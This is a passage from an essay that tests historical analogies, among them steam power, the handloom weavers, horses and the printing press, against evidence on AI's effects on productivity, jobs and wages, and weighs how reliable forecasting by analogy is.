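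By share of working hours, AI in 2025 was at about the level of electric motors in 1900. AI looks far ahead in the "spread" column because the column compares how much work engines and motors did with how many people had tried a chatbot.

Crafts counts about 80 years from Watt's engine to steam's main effect and about 40 years for electricity. Computers paid off faster still, adding 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. Crafts suggests the real puzzle about computers is why people expected so much so soon. Kishtainy reasonably infers from this record that AI will pay off faster than earlier technologies did. But extending the series to predict a date would be a mistake, because each lag depends on where the count starts. Steam's lag would be 57 years longer if the count began with Thomas Newcomen's engine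 of 1712.

### More code, but not much more software

Software is the best place to look for an economic effect, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the extra work was probably not junk. But the order also gave developers a reason to split one change into two, so the number of pull requests may overstate how much more they produced.

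Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match either.

Narayanan's description of programming can explain a gap of this size. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work. If a team writes code 2.8 times as fast and the other work takes as long as before, each project takes 79 percent of the time it used to, so the team finishes 27 percent more projects. Even if writing code took no time, the team would finish only 50 percent more. The 27 percent figure is close to 30 percent partly by luck, since "a third" is a rough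 guess and coding activity is not the same as speed.

Reliability helps explain why the other two-thirds has been harder to speed up. An AI agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time might always succeed at the same tasks, which a firm could then hand over completely. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task, so somebody would have to check all its work. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only 5 or 10 percentage points.

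Scientists describe a similar bottleneck. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk.

These results favor Narayanan and Kapoor so far, but they don't show that the human share of the work is fixed. On some research tasks, AI can already choose experiments more efficiently than experts, which is closer to deciding what to build than to writing code. If AI begins to take over deciding what to build and delivering it, software releases should start to catch up with coding activity. The case for slow adaptation will be much stronger if releases stay far behind while the models keep improving.

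### Everyday life

In his July talk, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great scientific inventions. In September, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This counts against his judgment of what AI could do but not his economic forecast, because he and Kapoor expect AI to affect the economy slowly even if its capabilities advance rapidly.

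In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) asks how many Americans will care about the Navier–Stokes result. He called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" that September, after a few weeks away for his wedding. He had used it only for searching and for creative work such as a seating chart. Family, food, transport and entertainment had barely changed. He thinks AI is in the first five years of a process that will take about fifty, though he expects it to become as basic as electricity for office work much sooner.

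This is one person's impression, but a useful one because Lambert works on AI and believes it is important. His comparison with the past is less convincing. He writes that earlier industrial revolutions gave ordinary people life-changing goods, beginning with cheaper clothing in the late eighteenth century, whereas AI has given them few. Steam had little to do with that early clothing because, as Crafts notes, inventors developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. Electricity was also slow to reach ordinary people. In 1899, twenty years after Edison's light bulb, only about 3 percent of American homes had electric light.

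## What did industrialization do to workers, and will AI do the same?

A technology that eventually makes a country rich can still leave many of its workers no better off for decades. People who expect this from AI often cite Engels' pause, the decades of early British industrialization in which output per worker rose while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) barely rose. Others point to the handloom weavers, whose trade boomed and then collapsed, or to horses, which engines replaced almost completely.

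### Engels' pause

The economic historian Robert Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English industrial workers in 1845. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compared the most widely used estimates of output and wages.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

A 12 percent rise over sixty years is about 0.2 percent a year, so a worker's pay would have grown only 8 percent over forty years of work. On Allen's figures, wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. The rate of profit, meanwhile, rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth.

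Allen explains the pause and its end with one model. New machines raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so profits rose. Owners invested part of their profits, and by about 1850 Britain had enough factories, houses and railways for wages to start keeping up with output. Population growth prolonged the pause because much of the new capital went to equip the added workers. When Allen ran the model without population growth, wages barely lagged behind output.

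In this model, a pause in wage growth ends without any change in policy, but only because machines are a poor substitute for workers. As Britain added machines, its workers became more valuable. If AI could do most people's jobs, owners could invest their profits in more AI, and wages would not have to catch up.

### The dispute over wages

Allen's 12 percent figure comes from Charles Feinstein's pessimistic 1998 wage series. Gregory Clark is much more optimistic in work that includes *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), a study of building workers' pay. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, using the pay of workers hired by the year, also found faster growth than Feinstein did. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) sets out the competing figures and corrects Allen's figure for growth in output per worker from 46 percent to 39 percent.

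| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

On Clark's figures, wages grew faster than output and there was no pause over the period as a whole. Much of his disagreement with Feinstein is about prices. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen built an index from what he considered the best parts of both men's work, and it was much closer to Feinstein's. He adds that wages stall for part of the period even with Clark's price index. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the optimistic series. Some pause is therefore likely, though milder than the contrast between 46 and 12 percent suggests.

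Crafts disagrees with Allen about who gained. Wages can stagnate even if employers don't take a larger share of revenue. Suppose a worker makes 100 yards of cloth worth £50 and earns £30. With better machines the worker makes 150 yards, but the price of cloth falls by a third, so the output is still worth £50 and the worker still earns £30. If the price of bread hasn't changed, the worker can't buy any more of it. The worker's share is still 60 percent, and the gain has gone to people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

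Something like this happened in Britain, where cotton goods became cheaper and made up a large part of exports. Crafts estimates that labor's share of national income rose from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell from 56 to 44 percent. In Crafts's figures, profits also took a growing share, but this came out of landowners' share, which fell from 22 percent in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860. He adds that in earlier centuries such fast population growth would have cut wages by perhaps a quarter, so even a small rise was an achievement.

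In December 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants faster adoption of technology, published *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, which calls the gloomy account "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". The account is contested, but the article doesn't show that it is simply wrong. It quotes a finding that workers gained even more after 1820 than optimists had thought, without mentioning that this comes from Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson's *English Workers' Living Standards During the Industrial Revolution* (1983), which Feinstein's series challenged 15 years later. The finding is also weak evidence about the forty years before 1820.

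ITIF's better argument is that output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year before 1830, so there were few gains to share. This helps explain slow wage growth, but it isn't evidence that wages rose quickly. ITIF (2020) had accepted, in a note on Crafts's paper, that wages grew more slowly than output per worker.

Optimists and pessimists agree that industrialization eventually made workers much better off, but they disagree about when. According to Econlib, an online economics library, pessimists see no marked improvement until the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists date it to the 1810s or 1820s, if not earlier. The difference is about one working lifetime. National averages also don't show what happened in particular trades, and nobody disputes that the handloom weavers were ruined.

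### The handloom weavers

Workers make cotton cloth by spinning raw cotton into yarn and then weaving the yarn. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted versions cut it to 300 by about 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024).

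Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand. The years from about 1780 to 1800 were the weavers' golden age, when some reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so thousands joined the trade, including many spinners who had lost their work to the machines. Britain had 108,000 handloom weavers in 1788 and 240,000 in 1820.

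Then inventors mechanized weaving too. The first power looms were hardly faster than handlooms, but by the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could produce up to 15 times as much as a weaver at home. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, about 14,000 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. Handloom weavers' average pay fell from 20 shillings a week in 1806 to about 8 in 1820 and 6 in 1830. Cotton factory workers' pay stayed at about 10 shillings a week from 1806 to 1820.

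Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in handloom weavers' pay mainly to the power loom, but the dates suggest there was another cause. In 1813 there was only one power loom for about every 90 handloom weavers, yet average pay in the cotton industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815, while factory wages held steady. Newcomers attracted by the golden age had probably begun to push down pay before the power loom did, and the power loom then made recovery impossible.

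Most weavers stayed anyway. Some valued their independence, and there were few other jobs in Lancashire, where many of them lived. There were still about 240,000 weavers in the early 1830s, but only 43,000 by 1850, so most of the jobs disappeared decades after pay fell. Someone judging the power loom's effects in 1820 by the number of weavers would have missed the harm.

The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. In 1821 he withdrew that view in a new chapter of his *Principles*, and he wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work that labor does, "there would be no demand for labor". Acemoglu and Johnson think he probably changed his mind because of the weavers' distress, which he heard about as a member of Parliament.

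Spinning machines and the power loom both saved labor, but they affected weavers differently because people still had to weave the machine-spun yarn by hand until the power loom automated that task too. Automation helps workers as long as it leaves them tasks that other people need done, and those who lose one task can move to another.

Higher sales can make up for the lost work only if they grow enough. If a machine cuts the labor in a yard of cloth to a fifteenth, sales must rise fifteenfold to keep everyone employed. British imports of raw cotton rose less than twelvefold between the early 1790s and the early 1830s, so even that boom would have been too small. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) makes a similar distinction for firms that adopt AI, between the change in demand for all workers as the firm becomes more productive and the change in the tasks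 left for each type of worker.

Acemoglu and Johnson find that new kinds of work did not become widespread in Britain until after about 1850. They also stress that workers had little bargaining power. Before 1832, fewer than one man in ten could vote, and weavers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Bargaining power affects how a country shares its gains, but bargaining alone seems unlikely to have saved a trade that anyone could enter and a machine could do far more cheaply.

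The weavers' case might also apply to software. Code is now cheap to produce, as yarn was in the 1790s, but people still do much of the other work that finished software needs. Those people should be in greater demand as long as AI doesn't take over that work too. If it does, they may now be in a golden age like the weavers', which lasted about twenty years.

### Horses

Horses are the extreme case, because machines left them almost no work. The economist Wassily Leontief argued in 1983 that people would become less important in production and might be displaced as farm horses were by tractors. He was mainly concerned with the end point of automation, while Andy Jones, an early researcher at Anthropic, uses horses to argue that this end point can arrive abruptly.

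In *Horses*, a five-minute talk that he gave in the summer of 2025 and posted that December, Jones argues that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. He starts with the steam engine in about 1700. Engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for two centuries, or 38-fold in total, yet the United States still had 25 million horses in 1920. By Jones's account, 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

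He gives two more examples, chess and his own job. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and within ten years grandmasters went from winning 90 percent of their games against computers to losing 90 percent. At his job in 2024, he and other longtime employees answered about 4,000 questions a month from new staff. Claude began answering some of them that December. Six months later, he was getting 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month.

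Jones's numbers somewhat exaggerate the speed of change. On the Elo scale, going from winning 90 percent of games to losing 90 percent takes a shift of about 760 points, or 15 years' progress at 50 points a year. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the American horse population was 70 percent below its peak by 1950 and 85 percent below it by 1960. The fall took some forty years, which is still quick after two centuries of steam but slower than Jones describes.

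Horses also lasted so long for much the same reason that weavers once prospered. Railways took over long journeys, but horses still had to move goods to and from the station. Early gasoline tractors could plow but couldn't weed a field of growing crops, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. Horses lost their place once trucks and smaller, more versatile tractors could do the remaining jobs. Their decline was abrupt partly because engines took over these last tasks, which a measure of steadily improving engine quality would not show.

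Jones's third example fits this account well. Employees asked many more questions when answers became easier to get, just as people bought more cloth when yarn became cheaper, but Claude did nearly all the extra work. Answering questions was only part of Jones's job, though, and he doesn't say that he lost the rest.

A common reply to the horse analogy is that comparative advantage will keep people employed. Even if AI is better at everything, it makes sense to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave other work to people. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) addresses the problem that horses must have had a comparative advantage too. The principle implies that there will be something useful to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. If a truck can haul a load for $1, nobody will pay more than $1 for a horse to do it, and an owner whose horse costs more than that per load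 to feed will stop keeping horses.

There are three better objections, each of which depends on a difference between people and horses:

- **Horses own nothing.** People own houses, pensions and shares, so they can gain from AI even if their wages fall. But ownership is very unequal, and someone who has only wages to live on gets little protection from it.

- **Horses can't retrain.** A person can learn a new occupation, though often not easily. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a study for the consultancy McKinsey, estimate that about 11 million Americans may have to change occupation over the next decade, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Retraining also helps only if AI doesn't learn the new job first.

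- **Horses don't vote.** Voters can tax the profits from AI and spend the money on people who lose work. Britain's weavers mostly couldn't vote, so in this respect today's workers are better placed than either. But a vote protects income more reliably than it protects a job.

Together these objections make it unlikely that people will share the fate of horses, whose owners stopped breeding them. But Leontief's point was about the value of human labor, and the objections don't show that it will last. Whether it does depends on what work AI leaves for people to do.

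### Jobs since ChatGPT

In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026), the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The actual number is about 31.9 million, 4.5 percent below the trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

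The researchers name AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates may also have reduced hiring, and many firms overhired during the pandemic. Of the 1.5 million jobs, 800,000 are ones that the trend line predicts but that never existed, so the figure depends heavily on assuming that the old trend would have continued. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI and that its partners include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. RAISE US therefore has an interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm.

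Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare occupations in which AI could do much of the work with occupations in which it could do little. They found no widespread loss of jobs, according to Smith (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. But by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. The gap, up from 15 percent a year earlier, came mostly from reduced hiring. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

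The losses are mostly where people use AI to automate tasks, and among young workers whose jobs rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment has grown among experienced workers whose jobs rely on knowledge gained through practice. The weavers' case would lead us to expect this pattern if AI makes written knowledge easy to get and leaves judgment to people. The gap remains after excluding technology firms and adjusting for interest rates. However, it shrinks after adjusting for education, some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps.

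Other studies find less of an effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. In October the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These results can be consistent with the payroll data, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and manages a store instead isn't unemployed, even though an occupation exposed to AI has one fewer worker.

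The evidence on pay is harder to reconcile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see little change in base pay so far. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, find the opposite pattern. Real wages grew 6.7 percent more slowly in the occupations that use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. That looks more like what happened to the weavers, whose pay fell long before their numbers did. But the effect was largest among low-paid service workers and absent among top earners. This is odd because people use AI mainly for office work, and it suggests that something else may have held down those wages.

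Even if AI reduces demand for workers as the power loom did, pay may not fall first. Merchants paid weavers by the piece and could lower the rate at any time. Employers today seldom cut salaries and can more easily leave a junior post empty. A drop in entry-level hiring could therefore be the modern equivalent of the weavers' falling piece rates.

### Telling the outcomes apart

AI could instead take over some tasks and create enough demand for others that most workers gain fairly soon. The three outcomes would differ as follows.

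| What to watch | Happier outcome | Like the weavers | Like the horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who lose work to AI | Soon find jobs at similar pay | Crowd into worse-paid work for years | Find few jobs that pay a living wage |
| Tasks next to the automated ones | Demand for people rises and stays high | Demand rises, then collapses | Demand falls nearly everywhere |
| New kinds of work | Appear quickly and go to people | Appear after decades | Go to AI almost at once |
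| Labor's share of national income | Fairly steady | May be steady, since the losses fall on certain trades | Falls a long way |

Labor's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, which suggests that AI has not begun to replace workers in general the way engines replaced horses. But if Crafts is right, labor's share also held steady while the weavers were losing most of their income, so a steady share doesn't rule out similar losses in particular occupations. To rule them out, researchers would have to follow individuals, including the young people whom employers in exposed occupations are no longer hiring, and compare their earnings five or ten years later with those of people who started work before 2022.

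Current employment figures are an even weaker guide to whether AI will replace people as engines replaced horses, because the figures for horses looked excellent until about 1920. A better early sign would be how quickly AI learns the new work it creates, such as checking other AI systems' output. People will have time to train for that work and earn a living from it if they keep it for years, but retraining will be of little use if AI takes it over within months, as Claude took over most of the questions Jones used to answer.

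## How well do historical analogies forecast?

Most AI forecasts based on weavers, horses or steam engines can't be checked yet. But people have also used history to forecast other things, and some of those forecasts are now old enough to judge. Researchers have also run a few experiments.

### Railways and spaceflight

In the early 1960s NASA paid the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to study how space exploration would affect society. One result was *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), a book of essays edited by the historian Bruce Mazlish. The contributors described how railways had affected American business, politics and culture, and considered what this implied for spaceflight.

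Mazlish concluded that no single invention has an overwhelming economic effect by itself, because it always arrives with other changes. He added that an invention helps some places and harms others, and that its effects depend on how far it has developed and which country adopts it. The economist Robert Fogel, who wrote one of the essays, doubted that railways had been so important. He had estimated that without them, American national income in 1890 would have been less than 5 percent lower, because boats and wagons could have carried most of the goods. If he was right, railways gave little reason to expect spaceflight to transform the economy.

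Mazlish's conclusions have held up, but mainly because they are so general that they are equally true of refrigerators. A planner in 1965 would have gained more from knowing that the Moon landings would end in 1972, and that spaceflight would affect the economy mostly through communications, weather and navigation satellites. Railways were a poor guide to these satellites because they carried settlers and freight, not information. The telegraph would have been a better analogy, though this is easier to see now. The first weather and communications satellites were already in orbit by 1965, and studying them would probably have helped more than any analogy.

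### Predicting how conflicts end

Conclusions as general as Mazlish's can't be scored. Measuring accuracy requires questions with definite answers that the forecasters don't know. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong 2004, published in a journal in 2007) used eight real conflicts. They included a threatened nurses' strike over pay, a troop buildup at the border between two countries in a dispute over a dam, a hostile takeover bid for a telephone company, and a sit-in by artists at a major gallery. Green and Armstrong disguised the conflicts where necessary and discarded answers from experts who recognized them.

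Experts read a description of up to two pages and a list of three to six possible outcomes. Some chose the outcome they expected. Others wrote down as many similar cases as they could think of, described the similarities and differences, and rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10. They also noted which listed outcome was closest to what had happened in each case. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome matched to the highest-rated case as the forecast. For example, one expert compared the telephone company's situation with a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3), so the forecast was the outcome matched to the bank takeover.

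| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts who thought of only one analogy | 38% |
| Experts who thought of two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Using a fixed rule to derive forecasts from experts' analogies improved accuracy. In 22 cases, experts made forecasts that contradicted their own analogies, and they were right only 25 percent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. Neither long experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with others improved accuracy. Higher confidence did not indicate higher accuracy either. In a related study, experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time and their low-confidence ones 41 percent, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’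 Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

The results are encouraging but not strong. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, and people who can think of two good comparisons may know more about the subject. The 60 percent figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Accuracy also varied widely between cases. Structured analogies were right 92 percent of the time about the dam but only 8 percent about the telephone company, where guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. Having people act out the parties' roles worked better than structured analogies in Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, with 62 percent of forecasts correct compared with 45 percent.

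Forecasting AI is harder than forecasting the outcomes in this experiment, for two reasons. Pay disputes and takeovers are common, so experts can draw on cases they took part in, whereas nobody alive has direct experience of steam replacing water power. Participants also chose among a few possible outcomes, which is easier than predicting a year or a growth rate. Still, the experiment gives some reason to compare AI with several earlier cases and to decide in advance how to combine them.

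### Likenesses that should not matter

Green and Armstrong relied on experts to judge how similar two cases were. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich had already shown that irrelevant details can affect a decision. In *Seeing the past in the present* (Gilovich, 1981), 42 political science students recommended how the United States should respond to an imaginary crisis in which a small country faced attack from an aggressive neighbor.

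Gilovich gave all the students the same relevant facts but varied the incidental details. In one version, officials gave the briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, the president came from New York, like Franklin Roosevelt, and refugees were escaping in boxcars. In another, the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War, the president came from Texas, like Lyndon Johnson, and the refugees were in small boats. Students given the Second World War details favored more forceful intervention than those given the Vietnam details.

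With so few students, the size of the effect is uncertain. But Gilovich found a similar effect among experts. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. Expertise therefore doesn't seem to prevent the mistake.

### One question, three dates

A reference class is supposed to protect against such mistakes by replacing one vivid case with a set of similar cases. Green and Armstrong retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about helping to design a school curriculum in Israel. The team members guessed that their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40 percent had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven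 years, and Kahneman's project ended up taking eight years.

The right class was obvious in that story, but often it isn't, because every case belongs to many classes, which can have very different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Green and Armstrong ran into it when they later applied their method to climate change, describing the target as "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming" and searching for similar cases. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), liked the general approach but found its execution "disturbingly flawed". The description of the target matters because someone who calls climate change pollution will look for earlier pollution rather than earlier alarms, and may reach the opposite conclusion before examining any evidence about the climate.

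AI raises the same difficulty. Suppose a forecaster estimates when AI will have its full economic effect by counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

| Source | Start | End | Years | Date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | iPhone, 2007 | 77 percent of American adults own one, 2016 | 9 | 2031 |
| Electricity | Generating stations, 1881 | Boom in factory productivity, 1920s | About 40 | About 2062 |
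| Printing press | Gutenberg's press, about 1450 | Cities with early presses have outgrown others, 1600 | About 150 | About 2172 |

The smartphone figure comes from Pew Research Center surveys. The printing figure is based on work by the economist Jeremiah Dittmar, who found that European cities with a press by 1500 grew much faster over the next century than similar cities without one.

The three dates span 141 years, although the rows differ only in their source. Averaging the lags doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster could change the mean (66 years) or the median (40 years) by adding television or the steam engine to the list.

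Even a single source can give several dates. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that the printing press cut the doubling time of European book production from 104 years to 43. At those rates, production would reach twice its old trend after 73 years and ten times after about 244. An analogy with printing can therefore date AI's full effect to 2095, 2172 or 2266, depending on what counts as a full effect.

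Some of these choices are better than others. The smartphone row measures ownership, not economic effect. American productivity grew slowly in the 2010s, so by the standard used for electricity, smartphones have had no clear effect. They are a reasonable guide to how soon most people will use AI, which most working-age American adults already did by 2025. Electricity is a better guide to productivity, because firms had to reorganize to benefit from it. Printing looks like the weakest of the three, because most Europeans in 1450 couldn't read, whereas anyone who can talk can use a chatbot.

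Asking what caused the delay in each case therefore removes the most extreme dates, at least for productivity. But it leaves only one case in the reference class, so 2062 is not a reliable forecast. The forecaster still needs evidence about AI to estimate how much faster firms will reorganize around software than around electric motors.

### How often does technology jump?

Historical cases can also show how often something happens. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know how likely AI is to improve abruptly, so it looked for abrupt improvements in other technologies. It measured each improvement by the years of progress it represented at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology's record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, so it arrived 95 years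 early.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, ship sizes and the power of explosives. It found 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead. For most of them, the earlier trend was too unclear to make the jump remarkable. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
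- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first nonstop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- intercontinental missiles
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures

Thirty-two percent of the trends contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. AI Impacts chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats the figure as at best an upper bound on the share of all technologies that will have one.

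Many of the jumps were also less dramatic than they sound. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that airplanes improved fairly steadily after 1903 but could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners, so steady progress produced a sudden jump in the speed record for crossing the ocean. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

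The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, it was some 400 years ahead of the trend. Figures for British warships suggest that growth was accelerating, in which case it was only 11 to 13 years ahead. The ship also lost money for years, so a large jump in a metric such as size need not have a large economic effect.

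Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a real leap. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times its power. Grace points out that they relied on newly discovered physics, on a chain reaction with a threshold, and on an enormous increase in spending. AI has had the increase in spending, but Yudkowsky and Christiano could not agree on whether it has a threshold.

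Neither of the AI trends that AI Impacts examined contained a jump of even ten years' progress. The best chess programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet was not far ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend covered only two years of competition results.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He judged that 12 of them, or 24 percent, had shown a big jump. He guessed that about a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which lowers the figure to 8 percent. This sample is less biased, but he classified most of the technologies by reading their Wikipedia entries and using his own judgment.

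For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30 percent chance of a large, clear jump at some point, with a 2 percent chance each year if AI is the kind of technology that makes such jumps. Together these give about a 5 percent chance in the first ten years. He said that he had no principled way of making the adjustment, and that the rates might hold only while people do the research. AI systems have since taken over part of that research, so his figures are a weaker guide than when he wrote.

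One commenter called the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless, since European ships may have grown steadily but the Aztecs had not been watching the trend. The objection is fair if the question is whether people will have time to react, which depends on who is paying attention as well as on the technology. But a base rate for jumps still helps forecast whether next year's models will be far better than this year's trend suggests.

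### When the belief comes first

Forecasters can also choose an analogy because it supports what they already believe. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected human-level AI to take far longer than most of his colleagues did, and he writes in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works".

Brooks compares AI to flight. Early AI research produced the equivalent of balloons, kites and gliders. Deep learning, the method behind today's systems, then supplied an engine powerful enough for airplanes, which changed war, trade and travel. But in this analogy human-level intelligence is on the Moon, and no improvement to an airplane will get it there. Reaching the Moon requires rockets, which work on different principles, and nobody has invented the AI equivalent. Brooks adds that we don't know how strong the gravity is. On a planet several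 times as wide as Earth, chemical rockets might never reach orbit.

The analogy explains Brooks's view well but doesn't support it, because its conclusion depends on where he puts the destination. Someone who expects human-level AI soon could put it across the Atlantic instead of on the Moon, and airplanes crossed the Atlantic through gradual improvement, 16 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Choosing between the two versions requires evidence about what deep learning can and can't do. Some has arrived since Brooks wrote, such as the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and it makes the destination look closer than the Moon. Brooks could still reply that an airplane that breaks every altitude record is not a spacecraft, because his analogy doesn't specify an achievement that would count against it.

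In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) suspects a different motive. He thinks people who feel uncertain reach for a historical story that ends reassuringly, even if they never mention the ending. For example, those who warn of a new fascism know that the old one lost, and those who warn of a new arms race know that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war. They also talk more about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, than about Hiroshima.

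Tooze wrote this in October 2026 to accompany a newspaper column on AI. According to the column's Chinese version (Caixin, 2026), the White House has explicitly linked its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project. That comparison may influence people much as the name of Churchill's hall influenced Gilovich's students.

His main objection to the comparison is that AI came out of private companies that sold search and advertising, and is now closely tied to financial markets. A sudden halt to AI investment might crash the stock market, which canceling the Manhattan Project would not have done. The amounts involved make such a crash plausible. Tooze (2026), in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, quotes a projection that investment in data centers and related equipment will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6 percent of American GDP a year. The Manhattan Project cost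 about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so even after allowing for inflation, the projected spending would pay for roughly forty Manhattan Projects a year.

This is a disanalogy in the strict sense if the question is how easily a government could stop or slow the work, but it matters much less for a question such as how long a country can keep a technical lead. Tooze is less convincing about analogies in general. Comparisons of workers with horses, or humans with chimpanzees, don't have comforting endings. He also uses comparisons himself, describing the present as *Dr. Strangelove* combined with *The Big Short*. His warning that people underestimate what is new still applies to the reassuring analogies, and a forecaster can respond by asking how the historical case would look to someone who didn't know how it ended.

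### Listing likenesses and differences

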